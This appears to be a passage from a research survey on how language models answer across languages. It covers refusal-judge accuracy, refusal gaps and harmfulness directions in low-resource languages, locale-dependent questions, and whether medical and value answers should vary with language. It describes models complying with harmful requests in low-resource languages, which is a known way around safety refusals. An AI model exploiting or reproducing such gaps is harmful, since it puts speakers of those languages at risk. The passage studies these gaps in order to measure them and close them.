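The judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the annotators on 92.5 per cent of replies overall, and on between 88 and 97 per cent in each language. High agreement was easy to reach because most replies were clearly not refusals. Of the 146 replies that the judge labelled as refusals, the annotators disagreed on 32, more than a fifth. The annotators found only 127 refusals in total, so the true refusal rates in low-resource languages are probably somewhat lower than reported. If the judge makes fewer such mistakes in English, the true gap between languages is wider than reported.

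A grader can also create a gap from nothing. Faruna's program looks for English phrases such as "I cannot", and treats very short replies as likely refusals. Suppose that a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful prompts in both English and Yoruba, and that such a program detects 98 per cent of the English refusals but only 60 per cent of the Yoruba ones. The measured rates would be

$$0.90 \times 0.98 \approx 88\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.90 \times 0.60 = 54\%$$

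which is almost exactly the reported difference between English and Yoruba. The detection rates here are invented, and Gemini may have written many of its refusals in English, where the program would catch them. Faruna acknowledges that the program would misclassify a refusal in Yoruba that used none of the English phrases. Only a person who reads Yoruba could establish how much of the gap is real.

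Human graders are better but not infallible. In the joint exercise, annotators sometimes changed their verdict when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few reviewers. The contributors still considered human review necessary, especially for subtle cases such as the warnings followed by partial instructions. Using a second model judge is cheaper. Neuwinger and colleagues had two judges from another model family grade 5,000 of their replies and found that the main results went in the same direction. The results are therefore less likely to come from a quirk of one judge, but all three judges may grade poorly in the same languages.

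### Failing to recognise harm, or failing to act on it

A model that answers a harmful request in Amharic may not have detected the harm, or it may have detected the harm but still not refused. The reply looks the same either way, so researchers have examined the numbers inside models.

A common method starts from the long list of numbers, $h(x)$, that a chosen layer of the model computes for a prompt $x$. Researchers average these lists over many harmful prompts and over many harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is called a harmfulness direction, $v$. Each prompt then gets a score:

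$$s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

A higher score means that the prompt looks more like the harmful examples. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* calculated $v$ from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85 per cent of the time, and even the weakest results were far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. This was true even of some languages in which the model rarely refused. The study concludes that information about harm is present in the model but often fails to produce a refusal.

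However, harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages. As an invented example of how this could cause the failures, suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the model refuses any prompt that scores above 2.5.

| Prompts | Average score | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in English | 4 | 93% |
| Harmful, in a low-resource language | 2 | 31% |
| Harmless, in either language | 0 | 0.6% |

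In the low-resource language, a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one 92 per cent of the time, yet the model refuses fewer than a third of the harmful prompts. The model can be described as recognising harm less clearly in this language, or as having too high a threshold for refusing. Both descriptions fit these results, and to that extent the choice between them is a matter of wording.

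When the researchers added the harmfulness direction to the model's internal numbers, refusals in low-resource languages rose, though it took a larger addition than in high-resource ones. This is stronger evidence than the scores alone that the scores are connected with what the model does. But the addition did not always work. The researchers also trained a small classifier to detect harmful prompts from the same internal numbers. For Qwen in Amharic, it flagged 84 per cent of harmful prompts, yet 52 per cent of all harmful prompts were flagged and still not refused after the addition. Among the harmful prompts that Gemma still failed to refuse, the classifier had missed 94 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for Qwen. The balance between the two explanations may therefore depend on the model.

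Ivanova's results point more towards a failure to recognise harm. She used silhouette scores, which compare each prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. Well-separated groups score near 1 and thoroughly mixed ones near 0. Harmful and harmless prompts scored 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir, so the languages with the fewest refusals had the most mixed groups. Adding the English direction cut the rate of non-refusals in Belarusian from 24 per cent to 1, but only to 41 per cent in Bashkir and 43 per cent in Tajik. A low silhouette score does not prove that harm goes unrecognised, because two groups can overlap in most respects and still differ reliably in one, which is enough for a harmfulness direction.

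Oppong and colleagues asked how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts reappears in another language. If $r_{\text{en}}$ is that difference in English, before any scaling, and $r_\ell$ is the corresponding difference in language $\ell$, the percentage retained is

$$\frac{r_\ell \cdot r_{\text{en}}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100$$

For literal prompts, it was below 10 per cent in 11 of the 12 reported combinations of language and model. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27 per cent. Results for localised prompts were similar.

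These results are hard to reconcile with those from PolyRefuse. In half of the combinations the percentage was negative, which means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. For Llama in Amharic it was −7 per cent, while the PolyRefuse study found that harmful Amharic prompts usually scored higher. Small positive percentages would not conflict with that study, because even a small shift can separate two groups whose members vary little. The studies used different prompts and different layers of the model, and one took its direction from English alone while the other combined ten languages. Until someone varies these choices one at a time, it will remain unclear how well the English signal applies to other languages.

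In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) favour the explanation that models recognise a harmful request but fail to act on that recognition. They point to a model that answered a general-knowledge question correctly in one language and then gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request in the same language, which suggests that it understood the language well enough. They also identified internal connections that are more active when a model refuses. Languages that shared more of these connections with English tended to have fewer unsafe answers, and disabling the shared connections reduced safety far more than disabling an equal number of random ones. This is good evidence that the connections help produce refusals, but it does not show why a harmful request in Bengali fails to activate them. The reason could be that the model has not recognised the harm.

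Fluent harmful answers are ambiguous for the same reason. Oppong and colleagues describe a model that complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, and they infer that it understood the intent. The model clearly understood the task, but it may not have classed the task as harmful, since a person can follow instructions competently without realising their purpose.

PolyRefuse takes its harmful and harmless prompts from collections that also differ in subject and style, so the harmfulness direction might partly reflect those differences. They could survive translation even if the model did not recognise a request as dangerous. Matched twins like those in MSafeTemp would make a stricter test because they share most of their wording. If the scores still separated the twins in Amharic while the model answered both, there would be much stronger evidence that the model recognises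 harm but fails to act on it. Researchers could also ask the model, in Amharic, whether each request is harmful. A model that calls a request harmful in one conversation and fulfils it in another has at least some ability to recognise the harm, although the question itself may prompt it to look for harm it would otherwise have missed.

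## Questions whose correct answer depends on place

A model that gives one emergency telephone number in English and another in Spanish may be correct both times, because the number is 911 in the United States and 112 in Spain. "What is the emergency number?" is a locale-dependent question, meaning that its correct answer depends on a place it doesn't name. That place, the locale, is the country or region whose facts, rules or customs determine the answer.

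The correct answer to many everyday questions depends on place. Waiters expect a tip in New York but generally not in Tokyo. The school year starts in April in Japan and in August or September in most of the United States. Adults can carry pepper spray in some form in every American state, but British law treats it as a prohibited weapon. People leave out the place because it seems obvious, and anyone standing beside them would know it. A chatbot may have little evidence of it except the language of the question.

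### What the translated question asks

One analysis treats the locale as an unstated input, so the set of correct answers $A(q,\ell)$ depends on both the question $q$ and the locale $\ell$. If the English question implicitly refers to the United States and its Spanish translation to Spain, the translation is not answer-preserving, and different answers don't violate the cross-lingual requirement.

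On a rival analysis, both versions are the same question, about the emergency number in whatever place the asker has in mind. The language is only evidence of which place that is. If a model answers 911 in English and 112 in Spanish, it has guessed a different place each time, and either guess could be reasonable but wrong.

Suppose a Spanish speaker in Chicago sees an accident and asks in Spanish for the emergency number. She needs 911. If the Spanish wording made this a question about Spain, the correct answer would be 112, which is absurd. Defenders of the unstated argument can reply that the asker's situation supplies the missing place, whatever language she uses. But then translating her question doesn't change the place, so the analysis no longer justifies different answers in the two languages. The evidence analysis handles her case directly and also explains why a remark such as "I've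 just moved to Chicago" should outweigh the language.

The unstated argument works better for questions about language itself. The first letter of the alphabet is A for someone asking in English and aleph for someone asking in Hebrew, even if the Hebrew speaker lives in Paris. The language of a question can also change what a name refers to. *XLQA* (Roh, Ju and Lee, 2025) gives the example "How long did it take the Twin Towers to be built?" In English this refers to the World Trade Center in New York, but a Korean reader may think of the LG Twin Towers in Seoul. It is less clear that the Korean wording settles which towers are meant, since a Korean speaker may well be asking about New York.

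For questions about emergency numbers, tips, school terms and laws, the asker's circumstances determine which place the answer should apply to, and the language is a clue to that place. A translator can still accidentally tie a question to a particular place. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) told their translators to use the general Hebrew word for a parliament instead of "Knesset", because "Knesset" would have turned a question about any parliament into one about Israel's.

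### Language as evidence of place

Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, point out that a question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca, in Mexico, or a patient in Buenos Aires. The three share a language, but not much else that would settle a locale-dependent question:

| Question | Madrid | Oaxaca | Buenos Aires |
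|---|---|---|---|
| What is the emergency number? | 112 | 911 | 911 |
| When does the school year start? | September | Around the start of September | Around the start of March |
| What is the currency? | Euro | Mexican peso | Argentine peso |
| What is the legal drinking age? | 18 | 18 | 18 |

How much a language reveals depends on where its users are. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone writing in language $L$ means locale $\ell$ is

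$$P(\ell \mid L) = \frac{P(L \mid \ell)\,P(\ell)}{\sum_k P(L \mid k)\,P(k)}$$

Suppose a service has 600 users in the United States, 100 in Mexico, 100 in Spain, and others who never write in Spanish. If 10 per cent of the American users and 95 per cent of those in Mexico and Spain write in Spanish, the Spanish questions come from 60 people in the United States, 95 in Mexico and 95 in Spain. A Spanish question then has a 38 per cent chance of coming from Spain and a 24 per cent chance of coming from the United States.

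Japanese is much better evidence of where a user is, because most people who write in it live in Japan. Mor-Lan and colleagues counted the countries with at least a million native speakers of each language they studied and found 20 for Spanish, 7 each for English and French, and 1 each for Japanese, Hebrew, Hindi and Italian. English is probably weaker evidence than its count suggests, since non-native speakers all over the world use it with chatbots.

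The wording of a question can further narrow down where the asker is from. A computer is usually an *ordenador* in Spain and a *computadora* in Latin America, and Argentines use verb forms that few Spaniards would. A six-word question often lacks these clues.

### Inferring, asking or explaining

When the user's location is unknown, a model can infer it from the language, ask for it, or state how the answer varies by place. Suppose 100 people ask in Spanish for the emergency number, 30 in Madrid, 50 in Oaxaca and 20 in Buenos Aires.

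| Policy | Reply | People who get the right number at once |
|---|---|---|
| Infer Spain | 112 | 30 |
| Infer Mexico, the most likely country | 911 | 70 |
| Ask | "Which country are you in?" | None, but all 100 after one more message |
| State how it varies | "112 in Spain, 911 in Mexico and Argentina" | 100 |

Inferring gives the shortest reply, and no single guess could do better than 911. But it fails everyone in Madrid, and nothing in the reply warns them. If the guess is right with probability $p$, a wrong answer costs $c$ and a clarifying question costs $k$, then guessing is better than asking only when

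$$(1-p)\,c < k$$

For a question about the start of the school year, $k$ is small, and asking where the user is located is often sensible. In an emergency, $k is large because delay is dangerous, and giving the wrong phone number is dangerous too. Stating how the number varies by place avoids both dangers.

A list of answers by country can get too long. The one in the table works because three countries share two numbers, though it leaves out Buenos Aires's separate number for ambulances. A list of legal rules in 20 countries would be useless to most readers, and a shorter list requires choosing which countries to include. A good compromise is often to give the most likely answer and say where it applies, as in "In Mexico it's 911", so that a reader in Madrid knows the answer may not apply to her.

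A model can also meet the original cross-lingual requirement by asking which place the user means or by listing the answers for different places, because it can ask the same question or give the same list in every language. Inferring the locale from the language violates the requirement by design, since the answer then changes with the language.

### Agreement once the locale is fixed

The requirement needs one change to allow for place. Let $f(q,\ell)$ be the model's answer when the question or the conversation makes the locale clear. For every locale $\ell$:

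$$T(q,q') \text{ and } A(q,\ell) = A(q',\ell) \;\Rightarrow\; E\big(f(q,\ell),\,f(q',\ell)\big)$$

Answers must agree across languages when the question is about the same place. Someone who asks for the emergency number in Spain should get the same answer in English as in Spanish. Answers about different places, such as Spain and Mexico, may differ.

The change matters because the original requirement rewards a serious error. A model that answered 911 in every language, to everyone, would be perfectly consistent. Fixing the locale doesn't fully solve this, as three invented models show:

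| Model | Spain, asked in Spanish | Spain, asked in English | US, asked in Spanish | US, asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 112 | 112 | 911 | 911 |
| Follows the language | 112 | 911 | 112 | 911 |
| Gives everyone the American answer | 911 | 911 | 911 | 911 |

The model that follows the language fails the amended requirement, because its two answers about Spain differ. The model that gives everyone the American answer passes. A further condition catches it:

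$$A(q,\ell) \cap A(q,\ell') = \varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; \text{not } E\big(f(q,\ell),\,f(q,\ell')\big)$$

If two places have no correct answer in common, the model's answers for them should differ. A tester needs to know that the emergency numbers in Spain and the United States differ, but not what they are, so this check also works without a full answer key. The check doesn't apply to the drinking age in Spain and Mexico, which is 18 in both. A model could meet both conditions with two wrong numbers, so the tester should use correct local answers where they are available.

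Most people ask the question without naming a place, and neither condition covers that case. The tester then has to judge whether the model's guess about the place was reasonable and whether the reply made that guess clear.

### Identifying locale-dependent questions

Benchmarks often mix questions whose answers vary with place with questions that only require knowledge of a place. "Who was the first president of the United States?" requires knowledge of American history, but its answer is the same in every language and country. The answer to "Who was the first president?" depends on place.

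For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), annotators read 2,850 questions from MMLU, a set of English exam questions, with 50 from each of 57 subjects. They labelled 28 per cent as culturally sensitive, meaning that a correct answer required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. The share was 68 per cent in the humanities. Most of the culturally sensitive questions concerned the West, with 64.5 per cent of the region labels for North America and 20.4 per cent for Europe.

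The 28 per cent is therefore a good measure of how American the test is, but it doesn't show how many answers should change in translation. Many of the sensitive questions come from subjects such as American history or specify the country, so a model that answered one of them differently in Hindi would be inconsistent. The share of locale-dependent questions is presumably much lower than 28 per cent, but the labels don't record it.

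Roh and colleagues set out to find questions whose answers do vary. They started with 3,000 English questions from existing tests and had GPT-4.1 translate them into seven languages. GPT-4.1 then searched the web and wrote an answer suited to the locale of each language. Where an answer conflicted with the English one, three annotators judged whether it was correct and whether the question was locale-sensitive. The result was 2,356 locale-sensitive questions, or 78.5 per cent of the 3,000. (*XLQA* prints 73.9 per cent.)

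That share is hard to believe. The published examples include "who is the coach for the Toronto Raptors?" and "who won America's Got Talent in 2015?", and neither answer depends on where the asker lives. The answers may have differed because the websites were out of date or GPT-4.1 made a mistake. A tester who counts such differences as local variation will miss the inconsistency they want to find.

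Agreement among the annotators offers less reassurance than it seems to. All three agreed about locale sensitivity on 84.7 per cent of the items on average, ranging from 80.5 per cent in Arabic to 88.3 per cent in English. Roh and colleagues also report that at least two agreed on 95.3 per cent, but with three annotators and a yes-or-no label, at least two must always agree. The 84.7 per cent has no correction for chance. If each annotator had said "yes" to 95 per cent of the items at random, all three would have agreed on

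$$0.95^3 + 0.05^3 \approx 86\%$$

of them. The annotators were probably more careful than that, but the agreement rate alone can't show it.

The models' scores are ambiguous too. In Japanese, the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 matched the reference answer on 42.7 per cent of the questions without a conflict and 20.1 per cent of those with one. Its score fell almost as far in English, from 59.1 to 37.7 per cent, so much of the drop must come from the questions with a conflict being harder in general, rather than from a failure to adapt to the locale.

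### What models know about particular places

A model can give the wrong answer for a place because it doesn't know the right one. Researchers test this by naming the place in the prompt. *GeoMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) gave 11 models prompts such as "In traditional Chinese weddings, the color of wedding dress is usually ...", with a list of candidate answers. The prompts covered the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya, and each came in English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili. Most scores were between 30 and 40 per cent, 2 to 15 points better than guessing.

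Asking about a country in its own language most often gave the best results for only one of the five countries, Iran. English was most often best for China and India, and Persian was best for the United States in all 11 models. Yin and colleagues suggest this is because people seldom write down what everyone around them knows. An Indian writer has little reason to mention which side of the car the driver sits on, but a foreign visitor might.

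The evidence for this explanation is thin. The words for "China", "rice" and "staple food" occurred together 25 times in the English Wikipedia and 3 times in the Chinese one, but the English Wikipedia was 7.6 times as large, so the rates were nearly equal. The main result also rests on few facts. The 3,125 prompts cover only 16 subjects, and because each prompt appears in five languages and five wordings, there are only about 25 distinct prompts per country. The models are old and were weak, so the finding is best taken as a warning against assuming that the local language is always best.

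Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2024), in *BERTAQA*, tested models on 4,756 trivia questions in Basque and English, about half of them on Basque culture and the rest on global topics. Most models did better in English on both kinds of question. But a version of Llama 2 with further training on Basque text answered the local questions better in Basque and the global ones better in English. The training also improved its answers to local questions in English, by 13.5 points for the largest model, so some of the new knowledge carried over to English.

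A more recent benchmark, *BLEnD* (2024), tests everyday knowledge such as common snacks and usual dinner times. It originally covered 13 languages and 16 countries or regions, with Korean used for both North and South Korea. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 33 language-place pairs. Local people supplied the accepted answers, and the questions name the place. GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5 per cent on the short-answer questions for the newly added places.

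For 13 of these places, the results allow a comparison between English and another local language. The table gives GPT-4.1's scores for six of them.

| Place | Local language | Score in it | Score in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | French | 78.6% | 67.4% |
| Japan | Japanese | 66.4% | 54.0% |
| Egypt | Arabic | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| Ecuador | Spanish | 53.2% | 61.2% |
| Ireland | Irish | 41.0% | 60.0% |
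| Morocco | Arabic | 31.2% | 43.4% |

Scores were higher in the local language for eight of the 13 places and in English for the other five. Both columns cover the same place, so the 19-point gap for Ireland means that at least 19 answers in a hundred were inconsistent or wrongly marked.

Some of the gaps may come from the marking. Ousidhoum and colleagues required an exact match with an accepted answer, after allowing for differences such as accents and word endings. They avoided a looser comparison because a croissant and cake for breakfast are similar in meaning but not equally typical of a place. A correct answer in unusual words is therefore marked wrong, which probably happens more often in some languages than in others.

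### What models assume when nobody names a place

Naming the place makes these questions easier to answer correctly, but most users leave it out. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan and colleagues wrote 44 questions that name no place, such as "What is the legal drinking age?", and had annotators translate them into 12 languages and collect the correct answers for 49 locales. They put the questions to 32 models with no further instructions and measured how often the reply included the American answer.

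Some agreement with the American answer is coincidence. The drinking age is 21 in Indonesia as well as in the United States, so "21" is the right answer to the question in Indonesian. The measure therefore subtracts the share of local answers that happen to match the American one:

$$B_{US} = P_{\text{observed}}(\text{American answer}) - P_{\text{expected}}(\text{American answer})$$

Across the languages other than English, the expected share averaged 26 per cent and the observed share averaged 50 per cent, an excess of 24 points. The excess ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

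In 6.5 per cent of replies, the model wrongly gave the American answer instead of the local one. Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, for example, one model gave the date of the United States Constitution. In another 8.7 per cent, the answer matched the American one but was also right in some countries where the language is spoken. For example, "911" as the answer to the Spanish question about the emergency number is wrong in Spain, but right in Mexico and for the many Spanish speakers in the United States.

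The largest group, 17.5 per cent, gave the correct local answer and added the American one. Asked in Korean for "my" international dialling code, a model said that it depended on the location and listed Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. Mor-Lan and colleagues count this as an intrusion of American norms, but a model should also answer this way if its policy is to state how the answer varies. A model that listed every country's answer to every question would mislead nobody, yet its excess would be 74 points, far worse than that of any model tested. When Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after training to follow instructions, the excess did rise steeply with the number of answers per reply. It is fairer to criticise the lists for including the United States much more often than countries such as Kenya.

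Replies that ask for clarification also get no credit. The marking program found neither a local answer nor the American one in 18.2 per cent of replies. These include refusals and irrelevant answers, but also cautious replies that named no particular value, some of which may have been the best available.

Within a language, the models favoured large and rich countries. In Spanish, answers valid for Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States were over-represented, while those for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador were under-represented. In French, answers valid for France were over-represented, and those for Haiti, Congo and Mali were under-represented. If a model has to guess, favouring populous countries is rational, because more of the people asking will live there. But someone in Honduras will then get another country's answer every time the two differ, and repeating the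 question won't help. Stating which country the answer applies to would take only a few words and at least let her notice the mismatch.

Models often fail to give a local answer that they can give when the question names the country. Asked in Japanese for the colour of a pumpkin, GPT-4o answered "orange", but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green". *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) tested this more widely, using questions with two options, one American and one local. It compared English questions that included "I live in [X]" with Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali questions that did not. The models chose the local option more often in the English questions, usually by over 10 percentage points and in one case by 68.

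The comparison changes the language as well as the information about place, so a model's weak Bengali could account for part of the gap. But the gap also fell sharply when Veselovsky and colleagues put just one local word, such as the name of a dish or a city, in front of the question. The models evidently had much of the relevant knowledge but often didn't use it when the language of the question was the only clue to place.

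When no country was given, GPT-4o declined to choose an answer for 64 per cent of the questions about cities and 32 per cent of those about names. The benchmark counts these as failures because its scoring is based on the assumption that someone writing in Russian wants the Russian option. But declining to guess may be the better reply to a Russian speaker in Berlin.

Stating the country has a drawback in open-ended writing. Stories written after "I live in [X]" were more alike, and a model rated them as more stereotyped. This matters more for a question about how people in a country live than for one about an emergency number, which has one correct answer.

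Models sometimes give the American answer even when the prompt names another country. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their test with prompts such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Among the answers that were still wrong, the share that gave the American answer tended to be higher in the more accurate models. A more accurate model can still make fewer of these errors in total. For example, a model with 4 American answers among 10 errors has a higher share than one with 8 among 40. The pattern suggests that this kind of error is harder to get rid of than others.

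Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, observed the default inside Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English. They asked it in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan, and used the logit lens to examine its layers. The middle layers favoured September, and the correct answer, April, appeared only in the later ones. A model trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese did not show this pattern. One question can't establish how common the effect is, but it shows that a correct local answer can depend on the last few layers overriding a foreign one.

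### Questions of local law

Both errors are harmful when the question is about law, and there is little evidence on such questions. *Location Not Found* has only three, on jaywalking, pepper spray and paid holiday. The American answer appeared in 59 per cent of replies in languages other than English, compared with an expected 54 per cent. This 5-point excess is much smaller than the 30 points for questions about government and infrastructure. However, two of the three law questions are yes-or-no questions, so a model that assumed American law would often agree with local law by chance.

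Correct answers can also vary within a country. The minimum drinking age in Canada is 18 or 19, depending on the province, and the minimum wage in the United States varies by state. Mor-Lan and colleagues accept any answer that is valid somewhere in the country, which is reasonable for measuring a model's assumptions but not for advising a person. The locale must be narrow enough to determine the answer, which for some rules means a city.

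Refusals can depend on local law as well. Buying and carrying pepper spray is ordinary in Texas but illegal in Britain, so a model that always refuses to advise on it would over-refuse in Texas, while one that always gives the same advice would mislead people in Britain. Users in both places would probably ask in English, so the model can't infer the country from the language. A tester who compares refusals across languages should therefore name the country in every version of such a request, or exclude the request from the test. Otherwise a model that sensibly assumes British law in English and German law in German will appear to have a refusal gap.

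## Whether answers on health, politics and values should vary with language

A question about the emergency number has one correct answer once the country is known, but questions about health, politics and values are often harder to settle. Doctors in two countries may treat the same illness differently, voters may disagree about a law, and two governments may claim the same peninsula.

Researchers disagree about whether a language model should answer questions on health, politics and values the same way in every language. Bui and colleagues reviewed both positions in medicine, where some want consistency and others favour adaptation, which means letting the answer follow the practices and ideas of the language's culture.

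### The case for the same answer

One argument for consistency is that translating a question about whether a drug works doesn't change the evidence. If medical answers rest on evidence alone, they should be the same in every language. Most people who build multilingual medical tests seem to assume this. Two such tests extend a Spanish medical licensing exam to other languages and keep the Spanish doctors' answers as the correct ones throughout, without input from doctors in other countries.

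The main objection is that medical advice depends on more than evidence. Bui and colleagues give the example of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. The American guideline and the one used in German-speaking countries both aim to identify patients at high risk of a fracture. The American guideline combines bone density with FRAX, a risk calculator with about ten variables. The other uses a tool that includes bone density, gender, age and about 50 more variables. Both draw on the same international research, but social and economic conditions and the preferences of those who write the guidelines also shape them. A patient near the borderline might qualify for treatment under one guideline but not the other.

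Defenders of consistency can reply that guidelines differ by country, not by language. A German speaker who sees a doctor in Boston needs the American guideline. Defenders who argue this way concede that evidence doesn't settle everything, but they can still claim that language should make no difference once the place is known.

A second argument is that two people with the same problem deserve equally good help, and if they get different answers, one of them may be getting worse help. Bui and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Xu and Hu, who gave GPT-4o and Qwen3 mental health tasks in English and Chinese. With Chinese prompts, the models made more stigmatising judgements and rated depression as less severe, which would be hard to defend as respect for Chinese culture.

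Equal treatment need not mean identical answers, though. Advice to see a specialist this week is useful in a large city but not where the nearest one is two days away. In workshops that Peters and colleagues held in Latin America in 2025, citizens and health workers also tied culturally appropriate advice to money, roads and distance as well as to language. But the language of a question is weak evidence about the other three. If a patient explains that she lives far from a hospital, the advice should change in the same way whether she writes in Spanish or in English.

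### The case for adapting the answer

The argument for adaptation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Medical guidelines, institutions and ideas of illness differ between communities.
2. A good answer takes account of those in the asker's own community.
3. The language of a question shows which community that is.
4. So the answer should vary with the language.

Health practices differ between communities. Nimo and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Bui and colleagues, note that roughly 80 per cent of people in Africa rely on traditional herbal medicine for primary care. The medical models they tested recommended Western treatments by default.

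A model can take local medical practices into account without endorsing them, although critics worry that doing so will lead it to endorse treatments that don't work. Someone who already uses a herbal remedy needs to know whether it is safe to combine with a prescribed drug, and a model that ignores herbal medicine can't help her. This reply to the critics is less convincing when a patient asks which of two treatments to choose, because the model then has to say what the evidence supports, even if the answer is unwelcome.

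The premise about language is the weakest, as the earlier example of Spanish speakers in Madrid, Oaxaca and Buenos Aires showed. Supporters of adaptation can answer that language is often the only information a model has about the person. Even then, the model can request the person's location or name the country whose practice it is describing.

Supporters of adaptation also argue that a single standard is often one country's standard. Dey and colleagues (2025) used HealthBench, a set of scoring rules for medical answers, to mark replies from a chatbot that gives Indian women information on sexual and reproductive health. The chatbot lost marks for dietary advice suited to India because it didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States, and for breastfeeding advice because it left out American federal law.

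The fault may lie in these scoring rules, since better ones would judge advice for India by Indian conditions. But until someone writes them, a tester who treats the English answer as correct will spread American norms to other languages. This is a strong argument against using English as the standard, but a weaker one for letting answers vary with language, because a woman in Mumbai needs advice suited to India whether she asks in Hindi or in English.

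### What to say and how to say it

Separating the content of an answer from its delivery makes much of the dispute easier to resolve. A model might give two patients the same diagnosis, risks and treatment options, but speak to one as an individual and suggest that the other discuss the decision with her family. Peters and colleagues found that in Latin America the family, not the patient alone, often makes medical decisions. Answer equivalence ($E$) compares meaning, so it can allow for differences in tone, examples and forms of address.

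It is not always clear whether two answers differ only in tone or also in substance. "Go to hospital tonight" and "It might be wise to see a doctor" differ in tone, but a patient given the second answer could delay treatment and die. A reasonable test is whether both readers would have the same understanding of the facts, the risks and what to do next.

Missing information causes a similar problem. In *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level*, Calvo-Bartolomé, Aldana and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions between languages in the documents behind a question-answering system. They found that some apparent contradictions arose because the retrieved passage didn't fully match the question, and they warn that incomplete answers can make a system seem to contradict itself. They conclude that people will still have to check the results.

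Bui and colleagues found no medical benchmark that separates questions that should have one answer everywhere, such as how a drug works, from those whose answers may vary, such as when to screen for a disease. They also found no study of whether consistent or adapted answers help patients make better decisions.

### A survey of 348 professionals

Bui and colleagues surveyed professionals in medicine, anthropology and natural language processing from Germany, Spain and the United States. They told respondents that AI systems sometimes answer the same medical question differently in different languages, then presented two positions. The first was that the answer should rest only on current scientific knowledge, regardless of language. The second was that language is part of cultural identity, which brings its own concepts of illness and health, so the answer should refer to that culture's medical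 practices.

The table gives the share in favour of consistency, averaged across the three countries. The last column gives the share when language models answered the survey while playing members of each profession.

| Profession | People surveyed | People for consistency | Models for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropology | 57 | 19.2% | 16.2% |
| NLP | 121 | 61.2% | 80.0% |
| Medicine | 170 | 53.7% | 83.6% |

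At least 75 per cent of the anthropologists in every country chose adaptation. The medical respondents were divided, with 65 per cent for consistency in Germany, 53 per cent in Spain and 43 per cent in the United States. Only the German figure was further from an even split than chance would easily explain. The American figure comes from 53 respondents and has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so a small American majority for consistency is quite possible. The gap between Germany and the United States was statistically significant, but it was one of three comparisons that could be made between the countries.

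Bui and colleagues suggest that American doctors may be more aware of cultural differences in medicine. They found that the share of medical research articles about culture was highest in the United States, followed by Spain and then Germany, the same order as support for adaptation. With only three countries, the two orders would match by chance one time in six.

The forced choice limits what the answers mean. Someone who thinks that a patient in Germany should get German guidelines, whatever the language, agrees with half of each position, because they think that language should not affect the answer but that science alone does not settle it. Respondents could write in another view, but Bui and colleagues assigned these replies to one of the two positions where possible and excluded the rest (fewer than 5 per cent). In 13 of the 44 relevant comments added at the end, the largest group,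 people wanted to keep the content the same and adapt the communication, a view that neither option expressed.

The sample has limits too. All three countries are wealthy and Western, and support for adaptation may well be stronger where traditional medicine plays a larger part in care. The groups of anthropologists had only 17 to 20 members each. Some of the medical respondents were apparently still in training, since they gave graduation years as late as 2030. The survey did not include patients as a group, although the answers would affect them.

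The models were a poor substitute for the professionals. Bui and colleagues asked each of 11 openly downloadable models to answer the survey question as a member of a given profession from a given country, 20 times per combination. The models came close to the anthropologists' views but greatly overstated support for consistency in the other two professions. They also reversed the difference between countries. For example, about 90 per cent of the answers given as an American medical professional favoured consistency, compared with 79 per cent for a German one.

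The models' answers on whether language should matter also depended on the language. When given no persona, Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from Cohere, chose adaptation all 20 times in English and all 20 times in German, but consistency all 20 times in Spanish.

### Polyglots and multitudes

Questions about values differ from medical ones because often no evidence could settle them. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) describes two ways a model might answer them. It might behave like one person who speaks several languages and holds the same views in each (the polyglot hypothesis), or like a collection of people who each speak one language and have their own values (the multitude hypothesis).

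To test this, Labat and colleagues used questions from the European Values Study, a long-running survey, in eight languages. The survey's own translators had prepared every language version, so machine translation could not distort the results. The researchers chose 24 statements that respondents rate on a five-point scale from agreement to disagreement. They also varied details that should not matter, such as the order of the options and whether letters or numbers marked them, which produced 5,760 versions of each question. They first tested more than 30 openly downloadable models on ten of the questions, then put all 24 to the seven most consistent models.

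They measured the effect of language by mutual information:

$$I(R;L) = H(R) - H(R \mid L)$$

$H(R)$ is the uncertainty about the model's response $R$, measured in bits, and $H(R \mid L)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the language $L$ is known. If a model always agrees with a statement in four languages and always disagrees in the other four, its response has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the language removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the model instead agreed half the time in every language, knowing the language would remove none of the uncertainty, and the mutual information would be 0.

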